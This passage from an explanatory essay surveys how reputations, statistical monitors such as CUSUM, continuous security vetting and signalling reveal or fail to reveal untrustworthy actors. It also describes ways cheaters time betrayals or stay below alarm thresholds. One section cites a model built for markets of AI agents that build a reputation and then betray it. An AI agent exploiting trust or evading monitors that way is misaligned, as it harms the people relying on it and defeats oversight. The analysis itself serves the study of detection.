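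Sellers can also exploit their reputations repeatedly if buyers forget past conduct. Mell (2015), in *Fooling Some of the People Some of the Time*, describes models by Liu (2011) and by Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) in which customers see only a limited part of the record. Reputations in these models rise and fall in cycles, or "bubbles". Once the last bad act has dropped out of the visible record, the seller has a clean reputation to exploit again. Longer records make the cycles longer. If a marketplace shows only the last year of ratings, a seller who cheats can restore a clean record by behaving well for a year, and then cheat again.

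Mell doubts that one-time customers reason as elaborately as most of these models require. In his model, each customer hears about a single past act, picked at random from those that people still remember, and trusts the seller if that act was good. Cheating is usually more tempting for a seller whom more people trust, because there is more to take. Under that assumption, very patient sellers keep building their reputations and very impatient ones never start. A moderately patient seller with a poor reputation behaves well until it rises past a certain level, then cheats until it falls below that level again. The seller's reputation therefore hovers around a middling level at which some customers trust the seller and others don't.

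In Mell's model, a longer public memory counterintuitively leads many sellers to behave less well. If customers remember 10 acts, one more good act raises the chance that the next customer trusts the seller by 10 percentage points, but if they remember 100, it adds only one point. The good act is remembered for longer in the second case, but the extra time doesn't make up for the smaller effect. With a discount factor of 0.95, Mell's formula makes a good act worth about 66 percent of the gain from one period of being trusted when the memory holds 10 acts, and about 16 percent when it holds 100. These figures apply to a seller who would otherwise always cheat. They also assume that each customer consults only one anecdote, so they are a poor guide to a site where everybody reads the full record.

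### Which grows faster

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) compare how much a seller with a given reputation would lose by cheating with how much the seller could steal. They designed the model for markets for AI agents, but it applies to any seller who can change names. In the model, a reputation has a level (how good the ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them), and customers trade more with a seller when either is higher. An honest seller earns a fee on the trade and chooses how much to spend on quality. A dishonest seller takes a share of the money customers have entrusted at that moment, then starts again with little or no reputation.

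The comparison is simple if reputations change slowly. For a seller with a monthly volume of trade v, a fee f and a discount factor β, honesty is worth fv/(1 − β). Betrayal is worth θv, where θ is the share of v that the seller could steal, plus whatever the seller can earn afterwards. With an assumed fee of 5 percent, stealable share of 80 percent and discount factor of 0.95, honesty is worth 0.05v/0.05 = v. Betrayal is worth 0.8v if the seller can never return, so the seller stays honest. But if the seller can come back next month under a new identity worth 0.3v in total, betrayal is worth 0.8v + 0.95 × 0.3v, or about 1.09v, and the seller cheats.

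In this example, each extra dollar of monthly trade adds $1 to the value of honesty and 80 cents to the value of betrayal, so a better reputation makes the seller safer to trade with. If a new identity is worth $3,000 to anyone, regardless of reputation, a seller with a monthly volume above $14,250 would stay honest and one with a lower volume would cheat. But with a fee of 3 percent, an extra dollar of trade adds only 60 cents to the value of honesty, and the temptation to cheat grows with reputation. Gatta and colleagues show that, when sellers post no deposit, temptation rises with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − β) and falls if θ is smaller.

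A small change in patience can reverse the effect of reputation. Gatta and colleagues use a stealable share of 70 percent and a fee of 6 percent in their numerical work. With a discount factor of 0.95, the critical share is 120 percent, so reputation restrains the seller. With a discount factor of 0.9, the critical share is 60 percent, and a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. They also solved the full model on a computer to check the simple formula. The results agreed closely when each new rating barely changed the reputation, but diverged as new ratings counted for more.

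Assuming a steady volume of trade leaves out the most dangerous case, a temporary surge. Suppose customers entrust the seller with ten times the usual amount for one month, after which trade returns to normal. An honest seller earns 0.5v in fees that month and keeps a future worth 0.95v, for a total of 1.45v, while a dishonest one takes 8v. If a dishonest seller can never return, betrayal is already the better choice in any month with more than about 1.27 times the normal trade.

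On these figures, the seller of the $20,000 item would need normal sales of about $75,000 a month for honesty to be more profitable than cheating, which is more than 20 times the actual amount. Real sellers don't all cheat in December, because many have a conscience, most have an address the police could visit, and few can keep 80 percent of a month's takings. The calculation shows how much honesty depends on these other restraints when a seller with a modest business receives an unusually large payment.

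### Cheap new names

In the worked example, the value of a new identity determined whether betrayal was worthwhile. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied what happens when people can easily replace their identities, one of the problems that Gatta and colleagues build on. Abandoning a damaged identity and starting again under a new one is called an identity reset. A seller who can get a new name for free has little reason to fear ruining the old one.

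The 0.3v in the example was the total value of one new identity, but a seller who can keep replacing its identity does much better. Suppose each new account immediately attracts 30 percent of the old monthly trade, and every month the seller robs its customers and opens a new account. This is worth 0.8v at once and 0.24v in every later month, or about 5.4v in total, more than five times the value of honesty.

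A marketplace could stop this by charging about 0.22v for each new identity. An honest newcomer with the same 30 percent of the trade would earn 0.015v a month, worth 0.3v in total, so the charge would take nearly three-quarters of their expected earnings. Without such a charge, buyers have to protect themselves by treating every newcomer as a possible returning thief, so honest newcomers still bear much of the cost of other people's resets, through lost trade.

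Gatta and colleagues find that betrayal is more attractive when a seller can keep the old account with somewhat lower ratings than when the marketplace forces a new start. An account with ten years of history and a slightly worse average may still bring in more trade than an empty profile. Closing the account of a seller caught stealing therefore deters theft more than adding one bad rating to a long record, provided that the seller's new account starts from nothing.

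### What happened on eBay

These models assume that a damaged reputation costs the seller money. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) tested this using the histories of a panel of eBay sellers. After a seller's first negative feedback, sales went from growing 5 percent a week to shrinking 8 percent a week. Buyers evidently read the record, which gave sellers a strong reason to avoid the first complaint.

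Sellers had less reason to behave well after the first negative rating. Later negative ratings had much less effect than the first, and they arrived 25 percent faster, which fits the idea that a seller behaves worse when there is less to protect. On the assumptions of the worked example, a seller would gain by stealing a month's payments if their trade will shrink by more than about 1.3 percent a month. These sellers' trade was shrinking by 8 percent a week, at least for a time.

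Cabral and Hortacsu also found that eBay sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. The increase in complaints is consistent with sellers cashing in on their reputations. The higher exit rate among sellers with low reputations fits that explanation less well, because a seller who planned to exploit a reputation should do so while it is good.

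There are more ordinary explanations that don't require anyone to have planned a theft. In a 2004 version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu suggested that a first negative rating lowers the seller's reputation and the seller responds by making less effort. Sales and prices fall, more complaints follow, and sellers with worse records are more likely to leave (and may return under a new identity). The causes could also run the other way, if a seller who has already found another job packs the last orders carelessly. Or the first complaint may have made other buyers more willing to complain.

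Success can make a seller careless. When they assume that sellers never steal, Gatta and colleagues find that the most profitable level of effort rises with the length of a seller's record but falls as the rating rises, since a seller with nearly perfect ratings has little to gain from better ones. A decline in service by a highly rated seller could therefore reflect either a planned betrayal or complacency.

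Data on individual orders could distinguish sellers who exploit their reputations from sellers who lose interest better than counts of negative ratings can. A seller exploiting a good reputation should stop delivering while taking as many orders as possible, preferably large ones. A seller losing interest should deliver late and sell less. The published averages are good evidence that sellers' records affect sales and that service gets worse before sellers leave. But because they combine both kinds of seller, they are weak evidence of how many deliberately exploit their reputations.

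The 2004 version also predicted that better sellers would sometimes "buy" a reputation by collecting favourable feedback on purchases before they started selling. The eBay data were broadly consistent with this. The practice is a legal way for an honest newcomer to get started, but it also means that a buyer may send a large payment in advance because of a score the seller earned by paying promptly for small items.

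### Exit scams

Illegal online drug markets fit the theory's conditions more closely. Buyers usually don't know the vendor's name, can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment and are unlikely to call the police. They therefore rely mostly on vendors' reputations, whereas courts and banks help protect buyers elsewhere. In an exit scam, a vendor with a good reputation stops shipping but keeps taking payments, then disappears.

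The markets try to prevent this by holding the buyer's money in escrow until the goods arrive. Escrow protects buyers from vendors, but it leaves the market's operators holding a large sum of other people's money. In March 2015 the operators of a market called Evolution shut it down and apparently took about $12 million in bitcoin from escrow. In 2019 the operators of another market, Wall Street Market, took about $14.2 million in cryptocurrency just before the authorities seized the site.

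The simple model shows why an operator might run a market honestly for years and then steal the money held in escrow. Suppose the operator earns 5 percent of a monthly trade of v, has a discount factor of 0.95 and holds half a month's trade in escrow. Honesty is worth v and theft is worth 0.5v, so the operator stays honest. If the operator then expects a 10 percent chance each month that the police will close the market, the discount factor effectively falls to 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. Honesty is now worth only 0.05v/0.145, or about 0.34v, so theft pays better. Theft becomes the better choice once the monthly risk exceeds about 5 percent. The market's record hasn't changed, and customers who don't know about the risk have no reason to withdraw their money.

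The timing of the Wall Street Market theft fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The operators may have planned from the beginning to steal and waited for the escrow to grow, as Sobel's enemy would. Other cases are even harder to classify, because an operator can blame a hack, and when a market goes offline, its customers can't easily tell whether the operators or the police took the money.

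The known cases don't show how common exit scams are, because large thefts attract attention and vendors who quietly fill their last orders and retire do not. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to follow a group of vendors from the start and count how many left honestly, how many stole and how many the police arrested. The cases do show that some operators built businesses that thousands of customers trusted with their money, and then stole that money.

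Individual vendors also profit from the delay before customers complain, since they can keep collecting payments under their old ratings after they stop shipping.

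## How long does a record take to show that behaviour has changed?

When a seller starts cheating, their ratings still reflect earlier sales and take time to change. The detection delay is the time, or the number of acts, between a change in behaviour and the alarm that signals it. Part of the delay arises because victims must discover what happened and tell others. The rest arises because honest sellers lose parcels too, so it takes several complaints to rule out bad luck.

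If the marketplace seller stops shipping altogether, two or three complaints are enough to reveal the problem, but the seller can keep taking payments until they arrive. If the seller instead takes the money for one order in a hundred without shipping it, every complaint may arrive promptly and still look like an ordinary loss in the post.

### Cheating faster than the news travels

*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) describes a weakness of online markets that it calls reputation lag. Buyers usually pay before the seller ships, so a seller who intends to cheat knows this at the time of payment, but the buyer finds out later. Under some rating systems, the seller can cheat almost without limit before the buyer finds out. In the paper's simulated market, buyers learned 14 days after each sale whether they had been cheated.

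The damage depends on how many orders the seller takes before buyers start to complain. If buyers wait three weeks, as in the earlier example, a thief with the usual 40 orders a week takes $2,400. A seller who plans to leave can cut prices, attract 400 orders a week and collect $24,000 before the first complaint.

Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, simulated this kind of attack among 400 users who hear about the attacker only from one another. Whenever two users talk, they pool everything they know. A user refuses to deal with the attacker after learning of at least five more cheated deals than honest ones. If news spread instantly, an attacker who always cheated would succeed five times before everyone refused. If news didn't spread at all, the attacker could cheat each user five times, or 2,000 times in total.

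The number of successful cheats ranges from 5 to 2,000, depending largely on how fast the attacker acts. The simulated users hold about 4,000 conversations in total per unit of time. Attackers who act much more slowly than that do little better than they would if news spread instantly. The number of successful cheats rises steeply once the attacker acts about as often as the users communicate, then levels off near 2,000.

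Attackers gained most by completing all their honest deals first, waiting for everyone to hear about them, and then cheating as fast as possible. After 64 honest deals, each of the 400 users would tolerate 69 cheats, and would at first know only about the ones he or she had suffered. The maximum therefore rose to 27,600 cheats, and attackers who were fast enough and waited long enough came close to it. If news had spread instantly, the same 64 deals would have allowed only 69 cheats in all. Very fast attackers who mixed honest deals with cheats at random gained only about one extra cheat per honest deal, as they would have with instant news.

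In *The Reputation Lag Attack* (2019), Sirur and Muller proved that an attacker's best order of actions is to cooperate, wait and then cheat, if users give old and new acts equal weight. They also proved that faster communication among users hurts the attacker on average. But they knew of no well-reported real cases, possibly because people had classified such attacks as other kinds, such as fake ratings. They report that in Kerr and Cohen's experiments, exploiting reputation lag was mostly less profitable than other ways of cheating.

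The 2022 results may not carry over to a site like eBay, where everyone can see a complaint once a buyer posts it. The delay there comes mainly from shipping and from how long buyers wait before complaining. Acting faster than thousands of people can communicate online is also hard, although Sirur and Muller think it is certainly possible to act before news spreads where it takes hours, days or weeks to travel.

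A marketplace may be able to spot the attack before buyers complain. Sirur and Muller cite Johannes Sänger and Günther Pernul, who identified two signs of it, an increase in sales and a delay in ratings because the goods haven't arrived. An honest seller's sales could also increase in December, so the delay in ratings is probably the more useful sign.

### Telling misconduct from bad luck

Now suppose that everyone learns the outcome of each sale at once. An honest seller fails to deliver 1 percent of orders, and one day the rate rises to 10 percent. Buyers still couldn't tell from the next missing parcel that anything had changed.

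The British statistician E. S. Page published a method for this problem in 1954, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure, which factories have used widely to monitor quality. Each act's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new behaviour to its probability under the old. A failed delivery scores ln(0.10/0.01), or about 2.30, and a successful one scores ln(0.90/0.99), or about −0.095. The monitor adds up the scores as the sales come in, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

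While the seller is honest, the scores average about −0.07 per sale, so the total stays near zero. After the change, they average

0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.144

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old. It measures how much evidence of the change one act provides on average. It is zero if the two behaviours are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

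In 1971 the American mathematician Gary Lorden worked out how quickly any method could detect such a change. Suppose the monitor will accept one false alarm in every γ acts on average, and write D for the divergence. When false alarms are rare, the shortest average delay that any method can guarantee, whatever happened before the change, is approximately

ln(γ) / D

Page's procedure achieves this. If the monitor accepts one false alarm per 10,000 sales, ln(γ) is 9.21, which is also the alarm threshold. Dividing 9.21 by 0.144 gives a delay of about 64 sales, about 6 of them failures. At 40 orders a week, 64 sales take 11 days. If buyers wait three weeks before complaining, the seller will have taken about 184 orders before the alarm and failed to deliver about 18 of them.

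Reducing false alarms adds fairly little delay because the formula uses only the logarithm of their rate. A marketplace with 100,000 such sellers handles 4 million sales a week, so one false alarm per 10,000 sales would mean 400 false alarms a week. Cutting that to one a week raises the delay from 64 sales to about 105, which means roughly four more failures for each seller who starts cheating.

Small changes take much longer to detect. The previous section described a dishonest seller whose failure rate was 3 percent instead of 2 percent because the seller stole one payment in every hundred. The divergence between those rates is 0.0022, so detection takes about 4,160 sales, or two years at 40 a week. By then the seller would have stolen about 42 payments, worth about $830.

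The monitor also has to decide in advance what kind of change to look for. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tested a system for maternity wards designed to detect a 50 percent rise in the odds of a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's health. They used births from 2001 to 2004 to establish the normal rate, then monitored births in 2005. Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, point out that specifying the expected increase requires knowing about a problem nobody has found yet, and that a wrong setting can cause false alarms.

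A wrong setting can also let a careful thief avoid detection. In the example, 25 successful sales are enough to cancel one failure. A seller who knew this could steal one payment in every 26, and the total would keep returning to zero (ignoring parcels lost by accident). That is nearly four times the honest failure rate, but the monitor is tuned to detect a rate of 10 percent. A second chart tuned to smaller changes would eventually catch this seller, but it would also raise more false alarms.

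### Why past good conduct earns no credit

Resetting the total at zero prevents a good record from hiding a change. Without the reset, 1,000 clean sales would bring the seller's total to −95, and the seller could then rob 45 buyers in a row without setting off the alarm. With the reset, the fourth consecutive theft sets it off, no matter how long the seller's record was clean. *Debate*, a paper on methods of monitoring surgeons, gives the same reason for the rule: a decline in performance should show up quickly even after a run of good results.

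This works well against small harms that happen repeatedly. If six $20 orders fail before the alarm, buyers lose about $120, and the marketplace can then close the account. Some evidence also suggests that monitoring can restrain attackers who adapt to it. In *ReDS*, Akavipat, Al-Ameen and colleagues (2018) simulated computer networks in which each machine tracks which of the others give accurate answers. Some hostile machines attacked only part of the time to protect their scores, which limited them to a low and ineffective rate of attack.

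But the alarm can't prevent a single catastrophic act. If the seller steals the $20,000 payment, the failure adds the same 2.30 to the total as a missing $20 parcel. The marketplace could lower the threshold so that one failure triggers the alarm, but then an honest seller would set it off about once in every 100 sales, and it would still come after the money had gone.

Better statistics would not solve this. Suppose an honest actor would never commit a certain act, such as poisoning a customer. One instance would then be conclusive, and the detection delay would be a single act, the shortest possible. But that act is the harm the trustor wanted to prevent. To stop it, the trustor needs signs that come before any bad act, or some way to limit what one act can do.

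### Giving recent conduct more weight

An ordinary average responds slowly to change. A seller with 1,000 honest sales who then cheats ten buyers in a row still has a Beta score of 1,001/1,012, or 0.989. Jøsang and Ismail's rating system therefore allows for a forgetting factor, a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of old outcomes each time a new one arrives.

With a factor of 0.99, a sale keeps about 37 percent of its weight after 100 more sales, and the total weight of the record never exceeds that of 100 new sales. The same ten thefts now reduce the score from 0.990 to 0.896, a drop that buyers would be much more likely to notice.

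A shorter memory makes the score noisier. For an honest seller who fails in 1 percent of sales, an estimate based on 1,000 equally weighted sales will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. The typical error rises to 0.7 points with a forgetting factor of 0.99, and to 2.3 points with a factor of 0.9. An error of 2.3 points is more than twice the failure rate itself, so one or two lost parcels would often make honest sellers look worse than they are.

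It also means buyers forgive quickly. After the ten thefts, 300 clean sales bring the score back to 0.986, which takes less than eight weeks at 40 orders a week. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) describe a "con-man attack" that exploits this. The attacker cooperates until trust is high again, misuses it, and repeats the cycle, much like the sellers in the previous section whose bad acts dropped out of a limited record.

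A marketplace could let good conduct fade from the record faster than bad, but one terrible month would then hurt an honest seller for longer. CUSUM does something similar, because resetting at zero discards only the part of the record that favours the seller. I expect CUSUM to be better for raising alarms, and a long average to be better for comparing sellers whose behaviour is stable.

### Harold Shipman

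In 2000 a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Greater Manchester, of murdering 15 of his patients. A public inquiry concluded in 2002 that he had killed 215 people between 1975 and 1998. Families have to register deaths, so each one was recorded quickly. But many of his victims were elderly, so their deaths looked natural, and nobody was adding up the deaths for each doctor.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, re-examined the deaths of Shipman's patients aged 65 and over to see when monitoring could have raised an alarm. Their test adds up evidence much as CUSUM does, by comparing how probable the deaths were at the expected rate and at a higher one. It could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom they compared Shipman with. Most of the killings the inquiry identified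 took place between those dates.

The comparison matters so much because patients differ in how likely they are to die. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapted CUSUM to allow for these differences. Suppose a patient's expected risk of death is p, and the chart is designed to detect an increase in the odds of death by a factor of R. In the version that *Debate* sets out, a death adds ln[R/(1 − p + Rp)] to the total and a survival adds ln[1/(1 − p + Rp)], which is negative. If R is 2, the death of a patient with a 1 percent risk adds 0.68, while the death of one with a 30 percent risk adds 0.43. Accepting difficult cases therefore doesn't in itself make a surgeon look dangerous, as long as the estimates of risk are right.

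The researchers in the Shipman analysis also already knew which doctor to examine. A health service monitoring tens of thousands of doctors would get alarms about innocent ones too, such as a doctor who looks after a nursing home. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons*, a Lancet paper that uses Shipman as a case study, explains that a control chart separates ordinary variation from variation with a special cause. Someone still has to investigate whether that cause is murder, poor care or the doctor's nursing home work. Even an alarm in 1985 would have come after Shipman had killed his first victims.

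England now uses CUSUM charts nationally. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system at Imperial College that has generated monthly alerts since 2007, covering 122 diagnoses and procedures at all acute non-specialist hospital trusts. Its early alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

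### From periodic checks to continuous vetting

The US government has tried to get news sooner about people it trusts with secrets. Investigators used to re-examine people with a secret clearance every ten years and people with a top secret clearance every five. In 2021, the Department of Defense's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* announced that the department had enrolled all its roughly 3.6 million clearance holders in continuous checks.

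*Continuous Vetting*, a page by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, describes automated checks of criminal, terrorism and financial databases, as well as public records. When a check produces an alert, the agency decides whether it is valid and worth investigating. If so, staff gather the facts and may then help the person resolve the problem, or suspend or revoke the person's security clearance.

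On July 31, 2021, the agency received an alert about an arrest warrant for attempted murder, over an incident the day before. The person's next scheduled investigation was five and a half years away. *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation* (Jones, 2026) reports the department's own estimate that adverse information now surfaces about three years sooner for top secret clearances and seven years sooner for secret ones.

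Those savings are larger than we would expect if incidents happened at random moments in the cycle. An incident would then wait an average of two and a half years for the next investigation in a five-year cycle, and five years in a ten-year cycle. Late reinvestigations could explain the difference, as could incidents that tended to happen early in the cycle. Detection almost certainly became faster, but the size of the saving is less certain because the department measured its own programme.

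The old system of periodic reinvestigations has almost disappeared. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the number scheduled fell from 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026, and the agency retired them at the end of June, with a few exceptions. Continuous vetting covered 78 percent of the intended workforce, but only 54 percent of people in public trust jobs outside national security, where the target had been full enrolment by September 2025. The Council, which oversees the reform, rated progress on managing risk as "Poor", citing delays in improving continuous vetting.

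Faster alerts also create more work. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job site for clearance holders, reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. ExecutiveGov reports that the system covers about 948,000 contractors, roughly 25% of everyone enrolled, which implies about 43,000 alerts per quarter across the whole system. The number of open background investigations at the agency rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of follow-up on alerts. Some employees have been unable to change jobs until an alert was resolved, so part of the delay has shifted from finding information to evaluating it.

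Health regulators have made a similar change. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes pressure to replace regular inspections with monitoring that directs inspectors to the riskiest institutions. This saves resources, but a scheduled inspection can find problems that never enter a database. The US government has kept a small part of its old cycle for this or a similar purpose. Under a policy that DCSA (2026) announced in May, contractors with clearances must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

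Continuous vetting can report an arrest within a day, but only after the conduct that led to it. An employee who copies secret files but has no debts or criminal charges may not trigger any of the standard database checks. Some agencies therefore also monitor employees' computer use, which can reveal unusual copying while it is happening.

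## Which signs come before a harmful act, and how well do they predict it?

Before sending $20,000, the buyer could ask for a photograph of the item, talk to the seller on the phone or check whether the seller is in debt. These checks provide leading signals, but thieves also know what buyers look for. The buyer therefore needs to ask whether a thief could have produced the same sign and how often the sign is wrong.

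### Why some signs can be believed

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how an observer can learn from signs that people choose to give. In his example, an employer can't tell productive applicants, worth 2 to the firm, from less productive ones, worth 1. Getting y units of education costs a less productive person y but a productive person only y/2, because productive people find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everybody else.

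Reaching the education threshold, y*, raises anyone's pay by 1. It costs the less productive applicants y*, so they won't study if y* is above 1. It costs the productive ones y*/2, so they will study if y* is below 2. At a threshold of 1.5, only the productive applicants study, and the employer is right to pay them more, even though the education in this example teaches nobody anything useful. If studying cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer couldn't tell them apart. Economists have since applied the idea widely. For instance, the Nobel Prize's *A. Michael Spence* mentions that a firm may pay dividends to show that it is profitable.

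Reliable signs are harder to find in the $20,000 sale than in Spence's job market, because a thief gains more from being believed than an honest seller does. Spence noted in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* (2001) that signals are simple when both sides want accurate information to pass between them, but in markets with hidden quality their incentives usually differ. On the earlier figures, the sale is worth about $1,000 to an honest seller and $20,000 to a thief, so any fee high enough to deter the thief would also deter the honest seller. A reliable sign must cost an honest seller less than $1,000 and a thief more than $20,000.

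Showing the item to an independent inspector comes close to being a reliable sign that a seller is honest. A seller who owns the item might pay $100 for the inspection, while a thief would first have to obtain the item. But a seller whose item passes inspection might still not post it to the buyer.

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta applied this reasoning to trust in *Trust in Signs* (2001). People can't see one another's motives, only signs such as a manner of speaking, a uniform or a document. Deciding whether to trust someone therefore depends on deciding whether to trust the signs, which Bacharach and Gambetta call the secondary problem of trust. An opportunist will copy any sign that is worth the trouble. So a sign is informative only if trustworthy people can display it more easily than imitators can, and conclusive only if no imitator would find it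 worth copying.

Reputations also depend on signs. If a password is the only sign that the person using an account is the one who built its record, a thief who steals the password can pass as that person.

The amount of mimicry and the effort people put into detecting it also depend on each other. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models this with game theory and finds that the rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on what the mimics want. For example, suppose a marketplace can check a new seller's identity for $10, the check catches 80 percent of impostors, and each impostor who gets in costs the marketplace $1,000. Checking pays for itself if more than 10/(0.8 × 1,000), or 1.25 percent, of applicants are impostors. When the share is lower than that, the marketplace stops checking and more impostors apply. When it is higher, the marketplace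 checks everybody and most impostors give up, assuming that an 80 percent chance of failure deters them. The share should therefore settle around 1.25 percent.

If each impostor cost the marketplace $100,000, the share of impostors would settle at 0.0125 percent. So mimicry can be rare in the model even when the stakes are as high as genocide, as long as detection is moderately accurate.

### Reading people's intentions

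Honest people may also reveal their honesty without meaning to. The economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions such as guilt and sympathy make people cooperate, and that these emotions show in their faces and voices in ways that are hard to fake. If he is right, the buyer could learn something about a person's honesty from a conversation.

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993) using a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing, so each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. The 99 participants first talked for 30 minutes in groups of three. They knew the game would follow, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to pretend otherwise.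 Each then played the other two and predicted their choices.

Players defected 26 percent of the time. When participants predicted a defection, they were right 57 percent of the time, well above chance. But the percentages imply that, across 198 predictions, participants correctly predicted only 21 of 52 defections and wrongly suspected 16 of 146 cooperators.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two replications by other researchers and three of their own. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.2 times as high when the partner cooperated as when the partner defected, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 3.6. At that ratio, players who wrongly suspected 20 percent of cooperators would suspect about 35 percent of defectors. The results varied a lot, and in one of the new experiments, which had the largest groups,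 players did no better than chance. The analysis left out people who openly promised to defect, because their partners always believed them.

People seem to be much worse at predicting who will cooperate when nobody knows a decision is coming. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat for ten minutes in groups of three, then surprised them with a prisoner's dilemma. Two-thirds of the choices were to cooperate, but the students couldn't tell which ones. An earlier experiment had linked crossed arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face to selfish choices, but these gestures didn't predict the choices here. Perhaps the students hadn't yet decided what to do when they were chatting. Players in announced games can also ask each other for promises and watch how they answer, which may help them predict each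 other's choices.

Faces alone don't seem to help either. In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with 131 and 266 students. The students' judgments of strangers' faces were unrelated to how trustworthy those strangers had been.

The buyer could ask whether the seller intends to deliver. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined research on 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without equipment or training. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They judged 47 percent of the lies and 39 percent of the true statements to be lies, so a lie was only 1.2 times (0.47/0.39) as likely as a true statement to arouse suspicion. If the buyer had put the chance of a lie at 10 percent, a suspicious answer should raise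 it to about 12 percent. Police officers and other presumed experts did no better than anyone else.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people miss lies mainly because liars give few cues, not because people look for the wrong ones. Learning what to watch for therefore helps less than asking questions that make liars and truth-tellers behave differently. Seeming honest is also a poor guide. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports an analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which people believed credible-looking liars more often than truth-tellers who didn't look credible. A successful fraudster probably looks credible. Instead of listening for a nervous voice, a buyer could ask the seller to handle the item on a live video call and read out its serial number, which is easy for someone who has it.

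### Credit spreads and credit ratings

In lending, a market price can be a leading signal of default, a company's failure to pay its debts. Investors can insure against default by buying a credit default swap, whose yearly price is called the spread. If the spread is s and lenders would lose a share L of their money in a default, the insurance breaks even when the probability of default is about s/L per year. For example, a spread of 1 percent and a loss of 60 percent imply a default probability of about 1.7 percent per year.

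John Hull, Mirela Predescu and Alan White compared credit default swap spreads from 1998 to 2002 with announcements by the rating agency Moody's, in *The relationship between credit default swap spreads, bond yields, and credit rating announcements* (2004). Spreads tended to rise before Moody's downgraded a company. The downgrade added no significant information, but an announcement that Moody's was reviewing a company for a downgrade did. The quarter of cases with the largest increases in spread contained 43 percent of the downgrades, compared with the 25 percent expected if spreads contained no information. Watching only that quarter would still have missed more than half of the downgrades. In *Informational efficiency of credit default swap and stock markets* (2004), Lars Norden and Martin Weber also found that both the credit default swap market and the stock market anticipated downgrades.

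A downgrade is only an agency's opinion, however, and a sign that predicts downgrades may not predict defaults equally well. Spreads also overstate the risk, because insurers charge extra for bearing it. Hull, Predescu and White found in *Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums* (2005) that bond prices implied a default rate of about 2.4 percent a year for companies rated Baa, Moody's lowest investment grade, while the historical rate was about 0.5 percent. Market prices are therefore more useful for noticing changes in a company's risk than for estimating its size.

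Ratings move slowly partly because agencies aim to rate companies "through the cycle", changing a grade only when a change in risk looks permanent. Edward Altman and Herbert Rijken found in *How rating agencies achieve rating stability* (2004) that agencies wait until a rating is well out of line with a company's finances, and then correct only part of the difference.

Rating agencies have sensible reasons to change grades slowly. Some funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so a downgrade that the agency soon reversed would force them to sell and then buy back. Some loan contracts let lenders demand early repayment after a downgrade, which could push a weak company into default. But a lender who wants an early warning can't rely on a grade that agencies deliberately change slowly. Agencies kept Enron at investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in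 December 2001.

### Do safety indicators predict accidents?

The evidence on leading safety indicators is mixed. Restaurants are a good test because inspectors score many of them and outbreaks of food poisoning are common enough to count. Kathleen Irwin and colleagues, in *Results of routine restaurant inspections can predict outbreaks of foodborne illness* (1989), found that restaurants around Seattle with poor scores were five times as likely to have an outbreak as those with better scores. But Timothy Jones and colleagues, in *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (2004), analysed more than 167,000 inspections in Tennessee and found that restaurants with outbreaks had scored about the same on average as the others.

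A finding from Seattle may help explain the difference. Restaurants that kept risky food at the wrong temperature were ten times as likely to have an outbreak, so this one fault predicted outbreaks better than the overall score did. The overall score also counts faults that don't cause food poisoning, such as cracked floor tiles. Hopkins similarly pointed out that BP's injury rate measured the wrong danger.

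Many employers survey their workers about "safety climate", or how seriously the organisation takes safety. Jeremy Beus and colleagues pooled earlier research in *Safety climate and injuries* (2010) and found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. Workers may think a site is unsafe because a colleague has just been hurt there, so the survey may be partly a lagging signal. The most dependable predictor of injuries in the analysis was whether workers thought managers were committed to safety.

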